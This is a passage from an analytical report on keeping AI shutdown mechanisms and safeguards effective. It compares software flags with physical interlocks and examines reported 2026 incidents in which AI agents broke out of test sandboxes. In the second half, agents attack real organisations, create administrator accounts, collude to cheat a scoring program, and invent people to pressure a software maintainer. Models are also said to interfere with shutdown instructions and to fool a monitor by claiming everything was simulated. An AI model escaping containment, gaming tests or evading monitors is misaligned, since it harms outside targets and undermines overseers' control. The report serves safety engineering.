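The company also has to find every connection to the outside. A forgotten maintenance modem would leave the hall online while staff believed it was isolated. Just as technicians try to restart a machine to confirm that it is isolated, they should try to reach an outside server from inside the hall before they open the panel. This test would not reveal every hidden link, and a person could still carry a copy of the model out on a storage drive.

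Cutting only an AI system's network connection achieves the weak form of structural prevention only if the system counts as harmless when it can still compute but cannot communicate with the outside.

### Hijacked stops and false stops

Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, is the best-known opponent of kill switches in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement on the subject in August 2025. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that he was responding to suspicions in China, where a regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

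Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The GPUs run medical scanners and air traffic radar, so a hijacked switch could do great damage. He accepts optional software that the user controls, but regards a switch in the chip as a permanent flaw. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

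His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to decrypt private messages, and researchers found basic flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect because a kill switch would only stop a machine, but the example shows that a government agency with expert staff can make serious mistakes in a mechanism of this kind.

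Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, because foreign customers may avoid chips that an American company or government could turn off. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but the argument applies best to a secret switch that an outsider controls remotely. It applies least to something like the GPU-hall key, which the owner holds and nobody can operate from a distance. Forzani's switch lies between these cases, because a hacker would need the secret key to forge a trigger, but whoever runs the monitor could stop the chip without its user's consent.

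Reber's point about permanence is harder to answer. Building a circuit that software can't change protects the switch from tampering, but it also means that no update can repair the circuit, so any flaw lasts as long as the chip. If a researcher found a way to forge triggers, the owner of 10,000 affected chips could only replace them, isolate them or accept the risk. This is a reason to keep the physical part very simple. A mechanical disconnector has far fewer places for an undiscovered flaw than a cryptographic module, and the owner can replace the disconnector in an afternoon.

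Designers can also limit how far one false stop spreads. If each chip has its own key, an attacker who steals one chip's key can stop only that chip, although an attacker who takes over the monitor can still stop them all. Makers could include the switch only in chips for AI data centres, where a sudden stop usually leads to lost work rather than deaths, and leave it out of chips for medical scanners. Ma and Forzani also worry about a single point of failure, and they object that shutting down a whole chip interrupts harmless jobs. Their throttling circuits would allow a milder response when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

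Some companies can go ahead without Nvidia's agreement. OpenAI has since announced its own chip for running AI models, Jalapeño, and Ho leads the company's hardware programme. A company that designs its own chips can decide whether to include a switch, and it would then hold the key as both maker and owner.

### Legitimate repairs and copies elsewhere

Physical limits can also obstruct people who have good reason to disable a protection. Some faults appear only under normal conditions. For example, the stop controller in the GPU hall might work in every test with the network off but fail when heavy traffic delays its orders. Technicians could not open the panel to observe this fault, because opening it would stop the traffic that caused it.

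The company could simulate the traffic inside the isolated hall, or build measuring points that technicians can read without opening the panel. The machinery regulation similarly requires that users be able to test safety functions where applicable, and that manufacturers supply any special equipment needed. These measures will not reproduce every fault. For the rest, the company must either accept an unexplained fault or build an exception into the interlock, which careless people could use as well as careful ones.

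A lock could be dangerous in an emergency. If a worker is trapped behind a locked guard, colleagues must be able to open it without finding the right key, so trapped-key systems include emergency releases. Workers are rarely trapped behind the service panel in a GPU hall, so the company can omit the emergency release there, provided that the doors people use to leave the hall have one.

An interlock on one hall does not affect a copy of the model in another. A company that runs a model in 20 data centres would need interlocks in all of them, and would still have no control over a copy that an agent or a thief had already moved to somebody else's servers. Interlocks can only make such a copy harder to create during a repair, because the hall loses its outside connection before anyone can disable its stop.

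## Whether mechanical interlocks hold where software flags fail

A mechanical interlock costs money and slows repairs, whereas a software flag costs almost nothing, so an interlock is worth using only if it holds in cases where a flag would fail. The table compares a flag with an interlock that itself breaks a circuit, such as a trapped-key switch that keeps a machine's power off while its guard is open.

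| | Software flag | Interlock that breaks the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what can change it | Any person or program with write access, including an AI agent | A person at the device |
| Remote changes | Possible, on every machine at once | Not possible |
| Visibility | Only if a program displays the value | Usually visible to anyone who looks at the device |
| Wrong state that nobody chose | A bug, an overwritten value or a missed update | A welded contact, a broken spring or a wiring mistake |
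| Loss of power | Depends on the value the program assumes when it restarts | The machine stops, and the lock stays as it was |
| Testing | Many combinations of settings, again after every change to the software | Few states, but again as parts wear |

A company wants to be able to stop 10,000 servers remotely within seconds, but nobody needs to disarm their stop mechanisms that quickly. A software flag makes both equally fast. If a technician had to spend five minutes at each server to disarm its stop mechanism, disarming all of them would take more than 800 hours of work. Legitimate repairs would be just as slow, so this protection suits parts that rarely need repair.

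A mechanical interlock is easier to test than software flags because its contact is either open or closed. A program with 20 on/off flags has more than a million possible combinations, and nobody tests them all. The program also has to retrieve each flag's value after a power cut. If it can't reach the database and assumes that the protection is off, the power cut has created a bypass. A careful programmer would make the program assume that the protection is on.

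### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that used electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal, according to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software, some of it taken from the Therac-20.

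The last of these accidents, in Yakima, Washington, came from a variable that occupied a single byte of memory. Before a treatment, the operator used a light to position the patient, and a turntable held a mirror in the path of the beam. The software was supposed to keep the beam off until the turntable had moved. As Leveson and Turner explain, it failed as follows:

1. While the machine was being set up, one routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added one to the variable.
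2. Another routine read the variable. If the value was not zero, it checked the turntable's position. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.
3. A byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable went back to zero.
4. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly such a moment. The software skipped the check and turned on the beam at full energy with the mirror still in its path.

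The software disabled the check by accident. The programmer needed a nonzero value and had the routine add one on each pass, but the result was zero once in every 256 passes. The manufacturer, AECL, corrected the fault by having the routine store a fixed nonzero number instead.

A fault like this is hard to find by testing. A tester who examined 20 passes at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing the check work every time. After an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer blamed an intermittent interlock failure and modified the machines, but an official at the US Food and Drug Administration later concluded that the same software fault had probably caused the accident. The manufacturer told the hospital in Yakima that the changes had made the hazard at least 100,000 times less likely, so the hospital's staff did not suspect the machine when a patient developed strange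 burns in December 1985, more than a year before the accident with the one-byte variable.

The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from a different bug, which killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. If an operator mistakenly selected X-rays and quickly changed the entry to electrons, the machine could combine incompatible settings. The first patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. The actual dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, based on later simulations.

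The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and then not for months. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug. Leveson and Turner write that it was only a nuisance because the protective circuits did not let the beam turn on.

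The Therac-20 and Therac-25 allow an unusually direct comparison because they shared a software fault. The fault blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had independent protective hardware, but killed people on the Therac-25, which did not. This comparison covers only one bug, but the Therac-20's circuits also monitored the scanning that spreads the electron beam. Similar circuits would probably have prevented the last Yakima accident too, since the beam was not scanned.

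The hardware also kept the bug from being noticed. Fuses had been blowing in Chicago ever since the university acquired the machine, and nobody traced the cause until after the deaths in Texas. An AI company that installs a physical interlock should therefore record every time it blocks an action, because each block means the software in front of it has failed.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, explained the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

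Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Setting a flag to "yes" started it. In July 2012, Knight's engineers installed new code that used the same flag for a new purpose, and they meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

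Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight disabled this stop during maintenance by moving the counting to another part of the program, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Seven years later, another maintenance job started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the count, the server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

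The flag had the right value on all eight servers but a different effect on one of them, so a dashboard displaying the flag would have shown nothing wrong. To find the fault, Knight would have had to compare the software on the servers, or send each server a test order and watch what it did.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. During the incident, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first response to a software fault, but in this case the flag then started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

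Knight had also failed to end a test properly in October 2011. It used made-up data over a weekend to rehearse recovering from a disaster, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with narrow measures, such as a new item on a checklist, and the SEC criticised it for not asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

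It is less clear that hardware would have helped Knight. An interlock could not have distinguished the old code from the new. A switch that disconnected the program from the exchanges could have ended the trading sooner. The losses averaged about $10 million per minute, so disconnecting it after five minutes might have limited them to about $50 million. But somebody would have had to use the switch, and Knight had no procedure for halting the program. Its main risk monitor also raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that traders were supposed to observe. The case is good evidence that flags can fail unexpectedly, but it does little to support interlocks.

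### Machine guards that workers defeat

The strongest evidence against relying on hardware comes from factories. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied how often people defeat the protective devices on metalworking machines in Germany, working for the country's statutory accident insurers. They defined defeating a device as making it ineffective, so that people use the machine without necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend.

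*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported that people had defeated just under 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. This widely quoted figure averages estimates from 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists and the rest other participants in training courses. Safety specialists employed by the companies put the share lower, at just under a third. Even half the reported share would be alarming for equipment that is supposed to make accidents physically impossible.

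Inspectors also examined 202 defeated devices in detail. Defeating one took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters required no special tool or key. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. Workers often defeated a guard for one kind of task, such as setting up the machine. In 69% of these cases they left it defeated when the machine returned to automatic operation, which suggests that people forget to remove physical bypasses as well as software ones.

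Workers mostly defeated guards that got in their way. Of the reasons the 940 respondents gave, 43% had to do with saving time or raising output. Operators of the examined machines also wanted a better view of the work. Among machines whose guards people had defeated for setting up or automatic operation, roughly 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working, so a ban on defeating those guards would have amounted to prohibiting the work.

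In a later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people questioned between 2020 and 2022 estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% of them permanently. This does not prove that the problem has shrunk, because the survey counted machines instead of devices and covered many industries. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%.

The later survey is especially relevant to test and maintenance modes because 63% of respondents said people most often defeat safeguards when troubleshooting, 52% when setting up and 51% during repair. Half knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. At companies where superiors tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Managers' attitudes therefore seem to matter for physical protection as well as for rules, although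 a survey of opinions can't establish whether tolerance leads to more defeated safeguards or the reverse.

These percentages do not predict how often AI engineers would defeat a physical stop. A machine operator may open a guard many times in a shift, while an engineer might go months without touching the equipment that cuts a server's power. But an interlock that disconnects a whole hall of processors for every repair would be more of a nuisance, and someone would be tempted to copy the key.

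The German findings also support two of the advantages in the table. At 12 minutes each, defeating the guards on 1,000 machines would take 200 hours, whereas an administrator could change a flag on 1,000 servers in seconds. Inspectors could also often see that someone had removed or bridged a switch, although 5% of the operators did not know that they were working on a defeated machine. Apfeld and colleagues warn that their 202 cases may include too few defeats hidden in software, which are harder to see.

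### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) argued that the best remedy was to give users less reason to defeat safety devices, because many machines had no safe way to do tasks such as adjustment and troubleshooting. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, addresses both how users can defeat interlocks and why they would want to.

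Under the current edition of the ISO standard (ISO, 2024), designers should consider how a worker could defeat an interlock with everyday objects such as coins, tape, string or a spare key. One countermeasure is to code the actuator, the part on the guard that operates the switch, so that it fits only certain switches. The highest coding level has more than 1,000 codes, so a worker can't simply borrow an actuator from the next machine. But the worker can still unscrew the switch or bridge its wires.

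The 2024 edition of the standard, *Safety of machinery*, therefore also has a chapter on design "to minimize the motivation to defeat" interlocks. The previous edition already required manufacturers to assess whether users would have such a motive, as DGUV's *Schutzzäune und Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014) explained. If the assessment shows that a technician has to watch a tool while adjusting it, the designer can add a window or a slow mode with its own protection.

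The German surveys don't show whether the standard has worked. In the later one, 57% of respondents believed defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased. But many machines in use were built before the standard, and the high estimate for wood and metal processing suggests the problem is far from solved.

An AI company could do a similar assessment before it locks up its stop equipment, listing the jobs for which engineers might want the lock open and finding another way to do as many of them as possible. Suppose a stop controller's cooling fan fails twice a year and sits behind a panel that opens only when the hall is offline. Engineers would soon resent the panel. If the designer moves the fan outside the panel, engineers can replace it without touching the protection, and the panel can stay closed during almost all other work.

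### Switches that software only reads

A device that looks like a mechanical interlock can still depend on software, as a flag does. In ISO's terms, an interlock includes a part that "signals the state of the actuator or the key to the control system", which then has to act on the signal. If the control system is an ordinary computer, a bug or an intruder can prevent it from responding, even when the switch works perfectly.

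In 2017, in a cyberattack now known as Triton, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch with one position for normal operation and another for programming. Staff had left the key in the programming position while the plant was running, so the controllers accepted changes to their software. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt.

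Leaving the key there was an ordinary forgotten bypass, which an alarm or a time limit might have caught. But even in the correct position, the key could protect the controller only as long as the controller's software was intact. Turning the key changed a value that the software used to determine whether to accept new instructions, but did not disconnect anything.

A physical switch is still a software flag if software only reads its position, although only a person at the switch can set it. To count as an interlock in the strict sense, the switch itself must break a circuit that carries the power or data the dangerous function needs, or the current that holds the main power contacts closed. The machine then stops even if every program involved does the wrong thing. Interrupting a signal wire to a computer is not enough, because software still determines what happens next.

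By this standard, the bypass key that Kenexis recommends for chemical plants is a software flag. It keeps out an intruder who controls only the operators' screens, but not one who can change the safety system's program. A designer who wanted an interlock could make the key physically disconnect the programming cable. A trapped key could also keep the plant from running until someone returned it to its normal position.

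A switch that software reads can still be useful, but how useful depends largely on the program. A few lines of code in a chip that nobody can rewrite are far harder to subvert than a setting in a server's operating system. Many machines combine such a switch with a separate circuit that cuts the power, so the software can stop the machine gently before the circuit stops it for certain.

Breaking the circuit can also fail. A surge of current can weld two contacts together, and a weak spring may then fail to part them. ISO 14119 describes switches with "direct opening action", in which rigid parts force the contacts open without depending on a spring. The main power contacts can weld too, so engineers often install two sets in series and check after each stop that both have opened. Without this check, a welded set could go unnoticed because the machine would still appear normal, and the other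 set would be its only protection.

Only some ways of stopping an AI system can be built as a physical switch. A switch can cut a server's power or disconnect its network cable, but it can't end one job among hundreds on the same server or revoke a password that an outside service still accepts. Those stops have to remain in software, with a circuit-breaking switch as a backup.

### Flags that an AI system can change

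A company that keeps a software flag can make accidental failures much less likely. The Therac-25 skipped a check whenever a one-byte variable reached zero, one of its 256 possible values. If a program instead bypassed a protection only when it found one particular 32-bit code, and left the protection on for every other value, a random error would produce that code about once in four billion times. Knight's experience suggests never giving an old flag a new meaning, and retesting every stop function after moving any part of it.

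These measures work against accidents but do much less against a system that has a reason to change the flag. In some tests, AI models have interfered with software instructions to shut them down. The one-byte variable caused the check to be skipped on 0.4% of passes, at moments nobody controlled. A program that could write to such a variable could set it to zero just before the check mattered, and the check would then fail every time. The same is true of the 32-bit code if the program can look it up. A probability of failure calculated from past errors does not account for this risk.

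A flag that an AI system can write to therefore offers no protection against that system, though it may still be useful for stopping one that behaves as expected. An agent that can edit the program that reads the flag, install software on the servers or create new administrator accounts can achieve the same result as changing the flag. If bypasses expire automatically, an agent that can change the clock can also keep a bypass active for longer than intended.

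The company could keep all of these on separate computers for which no AI agent has credentials, which would cost less than new hardware. But the separation would then depend on access settings, which are also software flags. At least one protection has to depend on something that no program can change, such as a disconnected cable or a circuit like the one in Forzani's chip design.

It makes sense to put that hardware where someone would disarm the mechanism, and to leave the stop orders in software. Monitors and staff could then halt thousands of servers within seconds from anywhere, but a person would have to go to the equipment and open a lock to prevent a halt. An AI agent could still request a needless repair, but the technician could check with a colleague before opening the lock.

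The drawback is that AI agents could not do this part of the maintenance. An agent could read the mechanism's logs and suggest a repair, but a person would have to carry it out, even at a company where agents do most other maintenance.

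## Whether an AI system can be kept harmless while its safeguards are off

The weak form of structural prevention lets people switch a protection off only while the system is harmless. For most machines this is easy to arrange. A press without power can't crush a hand, and the European machinery regulation lets a robot move with its guard open if it moves slowly and the mode switch imposes other limits. An AI system under test has to run, often with its full capabilities, so its developers need some other way to keep it harmless.

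The safeguards are mostly classifiers, programs that block dangerous model inputs and outputs, such as code for breaking into a computer. Tests of a model's hacking ability run without them because they would block the attacks that the test measures. The results help the developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release. During the test, something else has to keep the attacks away from real targets, usually a sandbox without an internet connection. Anthropic considers such tests "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

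The incidents below involved classifiers and sandboxes, not a disabled kill switch. They are relevant because the weak form assumes that people can tell when a system is harmless and keep it that way.

### Three failures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

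| Tester | Safeguards off | Intended barrier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, and the instructions and automatic reviews that its public products use | Sandboxes without direct internet access | Failed. Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and monitoring for misuse | A partner's test environment, supposedly without internet access | Failed. The connection was open, and models broke into real organisations' systems |
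| AISI | Classifiers | A sandbox around AISI's own systems, with internet access on by choice | Held, but agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet |

OpenAI had early warning that its sandboxes were not secure. On 26 May, agents in training reached the internet through a software service that the sandboxes shared, and a team at the company noticed forbidden internet access around the same time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the shared service crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July.

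Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account is similar and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication. By 7 July, however, responders knew that agents had taken over part of the barrier. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 would have required a chemical plant in this position to show in a hazard analysis that its compensating measures were adequate.

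For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat for the whole test, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept such cheats. The sandboxes therefore failed to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet.

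The environment for Anthropic's tests, built by an outside partner, had a live internet connection from the start because of a misunderstanding. Neither company knew about the connection, and the model was told in its prompt that there was none. Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

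Open connections of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic to complain that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Like a shutdown mechanism, a sandbox can have hidden faults, so it has to be tested.

Testers can't count on a model to notice that a barrier is missing and stop. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite signs that its target was real. An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real, which in July made Anthropic somewhat optimistic about newer models. But when Anthropic later reran that model from points in the middle of the incident, it usually went on attacking, and Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous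 evidence that the internet was real. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently.

AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It ran 122 tests with seven models. In ten of them, all between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

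Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the first alert. The alert came from its general security monitoring because it had no monitor for the test itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

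### Demands that cluster in tests

The earlier formula for the effect of a bypass assumes that demands are equally likely at any time, and in these tests they clearly were not. Suppose a safeguard is off 2% of the time and half of all demands fall in that time. The safeguard then fails on at least half of all demands, 25 times the 2% that the formula adds for the bypass. Making the safeguard more reliable during the other 98% of the time cannot bring the failure rate below half.

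The table shows how quickly the problem grows for a safeguard that is off 2% of the time and otherwise works perfectly.

| How often demands arise during tests | Share of demands missed |
|---|---|
| As often as at other times | 2% |
| 10 times as often | 17% |
| 49 times as often | 50% |
| 100 times as often | 67% |

The true ratio is unknown, but a factor of 100 is plausible. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Both conditions used a cybersecurity test, and ordinary users rarely ask for a cyberattack, so the gap between testing and everyday use may be even larger.

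Demands cluster partly because some test tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. AISI's prompts had a related fault, which in some runs led agents to wrongly conclude that they could not succeed within the rules.

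Testers also let models work much longer than customers do, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason more. Anthropic had six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

Safeguards may also be off for much more than 2% of the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. This gap was not part of capability testing.

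The simplest improvement is to switch off only the safeguards that interfere with the test. A classifier that blocks hacking would interfere with a hacking test, but a monitor that looks for agents leaving the test environment can stay on. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Although this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, it suggests that more safeguards were off than the test required.

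### Four candidate safe states

Cutting an AI system off from outside networks is the most obvious equivalent of isolating a machine. It prevents attacks on outsiders, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. But it makes tests less realistic, because human attackers use the internet, and less convenient, because agents often need extra software. Testers can keep copies of that software inside the isolated network, but every service added to a sandbox is another possible way out, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that existed for this purpose.

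A physical disconnection, as in the earlier GPU hall illustration, would leave fewer gaps than software settings do. But when an outside organisation tests a model, the agent's tools typically run on the tester's computers while the model stays in the developer's data centre, so at least one connection between them has to remain. To remove it, the developer would have to run the whole test in its own isolated hall or hand the model over to the tester, and handing it over would create a new risk of theft.

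Isolation also does not protect the systems inside the isolated environment. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain that access. Some of AISI's agents likewise reused accounts from earlier runs. A safe state therefore needs a separate environment for each run, and staff or software must erase that environment afterwards.

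Giving an AI system less computing power is the closest equivalent to slowing a robot down. Anthropic's seven bad runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have cut them all short, though some harm might already have occurred. But AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears, so a dangerous model could appear safe in a tightly limited test.

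Limits are more useful as a first stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI took this approach to training in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

A model without tools can only produce text, which is harmless unless somebody acts on it. Testers can find out what such a model knows, but not whether it can carry out a long attack, which is what most cybersecurity tests are meant to measure. As a compromise, testers can leave the tools on and have another model check risky actions before they take effect. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its checking model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it examined. A similar system at Anthropic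 would have blocked two of its three main incidents. These are good results for an extra layer of protection, but such checks do not make a system harmless.

The last option is to simulate the targets. In a full simulation, a second AI model generates the response to everything the agent does, so the agent has nothing real to attack. Testers can then study behaviour that would be far too dangerous elsewhere. AISI reported in September that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

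But an invented response can't show that an attack would work on real software, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet. Models that often encounter simulations may also mistake a real target for a simulated one.

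Giving an AI system simulated targets and removing its tools come closest to making it harmless, but these measures reveal the least about what it could do to real computers. A developer could therefore start with them, move on to short runs in an isolated network, and allow a full-strength test only if the earlier stages revealed no attempts to exceed the test's limits. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the early stages as tests would still pass them, so the final stage would need the strongest barrier.

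### Linking the safeguards to the barrier

The 2026 tests apparently lacked the link that the machinery regulation requires between disabling a guard and restricting the machine. In Anthropic's case, the models ran without their classifiers although the sandbox was open. A hypothetical link could work as follows:

1. Before a run, a small program in the sandbox tries to reach several outside servers.
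2. If any attempt succeeds, the service that runs the model keeps the classifiers on.
3. If all the attempts fail, the service turns the classifiers off for that run only.
4. The program repeats its attempts every minute. If one succeeds, or if its reports stop arriving, the service refuses to produce any more output for the run.

The program would have to run where the agent could not alter it, since a false report would defeat the arrangement.

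This link would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the connection was open when the tests began. It would not have prevented OpenAI's, because the agents found a route that a simple connection attempt would not have revealed. AISI wanted its agents to use the internet, so it would have had to leave the link out. The link can enforce a definition of "harmless" written in advance, but in two of the three cases that definition was wrong or missing.

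### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both have resumed with extra protection. In its own tests, a new classifier checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August.

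Anthropic has also asked its testing partners to run tests without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It asks them to check that each task has a solution, and to tell the model not to access the internet instead of claiming that it can't.

Before a series of runs, partners should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain it if the first failed. This proof test is similar to how engineers test one channel of a reactor's protection system while the others remain in service.

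Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught them. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's own explanations is therefore not fully independent of that agent. Replaying past incidents tests monitors only against failures that have already happened.

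People can also undo the benefit of a good monitor by dismissing its warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness.

OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. It also bars high-risk work from even indirect access to the internet, apart from a cached service for specific needs. On 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models would remain paused until it had moved them to the new environments, starting with safety research. By September, according to OpenAI, Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader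 use inside the company.

OpenAI planned two ways to stop a test directly. One was a tool for halting evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task. Control Room now serves a similar purpose for research jobs. The other was software that would end an evaluation if on-call staff did not answer an alert within a short time. This would close a gap in the 30-minute rule, which as published relies on people to carry out the pause.

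OpenAI has not said how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the total amount of computing its expanded monitoring uses is unknown. If that amount is large, there will be pressure to exempt low-risk tests, and somebody will have to decide which tests are low-risk.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and monitors that can block actions during a test. It also checks that tasks have a permitted solution. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

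In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a test with safeguards off, the safety case would need to identify the barrier that replaces them and give recent evidence that it works. Had this been required before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the company would have had to explain why a barrier that agents had just broken through was adequate. That might have delayed the tests, but a safety case is still a way of managing a bypass, and a company in a hurry could approve a weak case.

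## What laws and bills say about keeping a shutdown mechanism working

Lawmakers in several countries proposed kill-switch laws in 2026. Most focus on whether a company can stop its AI system at all, not on whether it can still do so during a test or repair. Neither of the two most detailed texts, a US bill and a British amendment, sets an interval between tests or limits how long a bypass may last.

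### The duty in the AI Kill Switch Act

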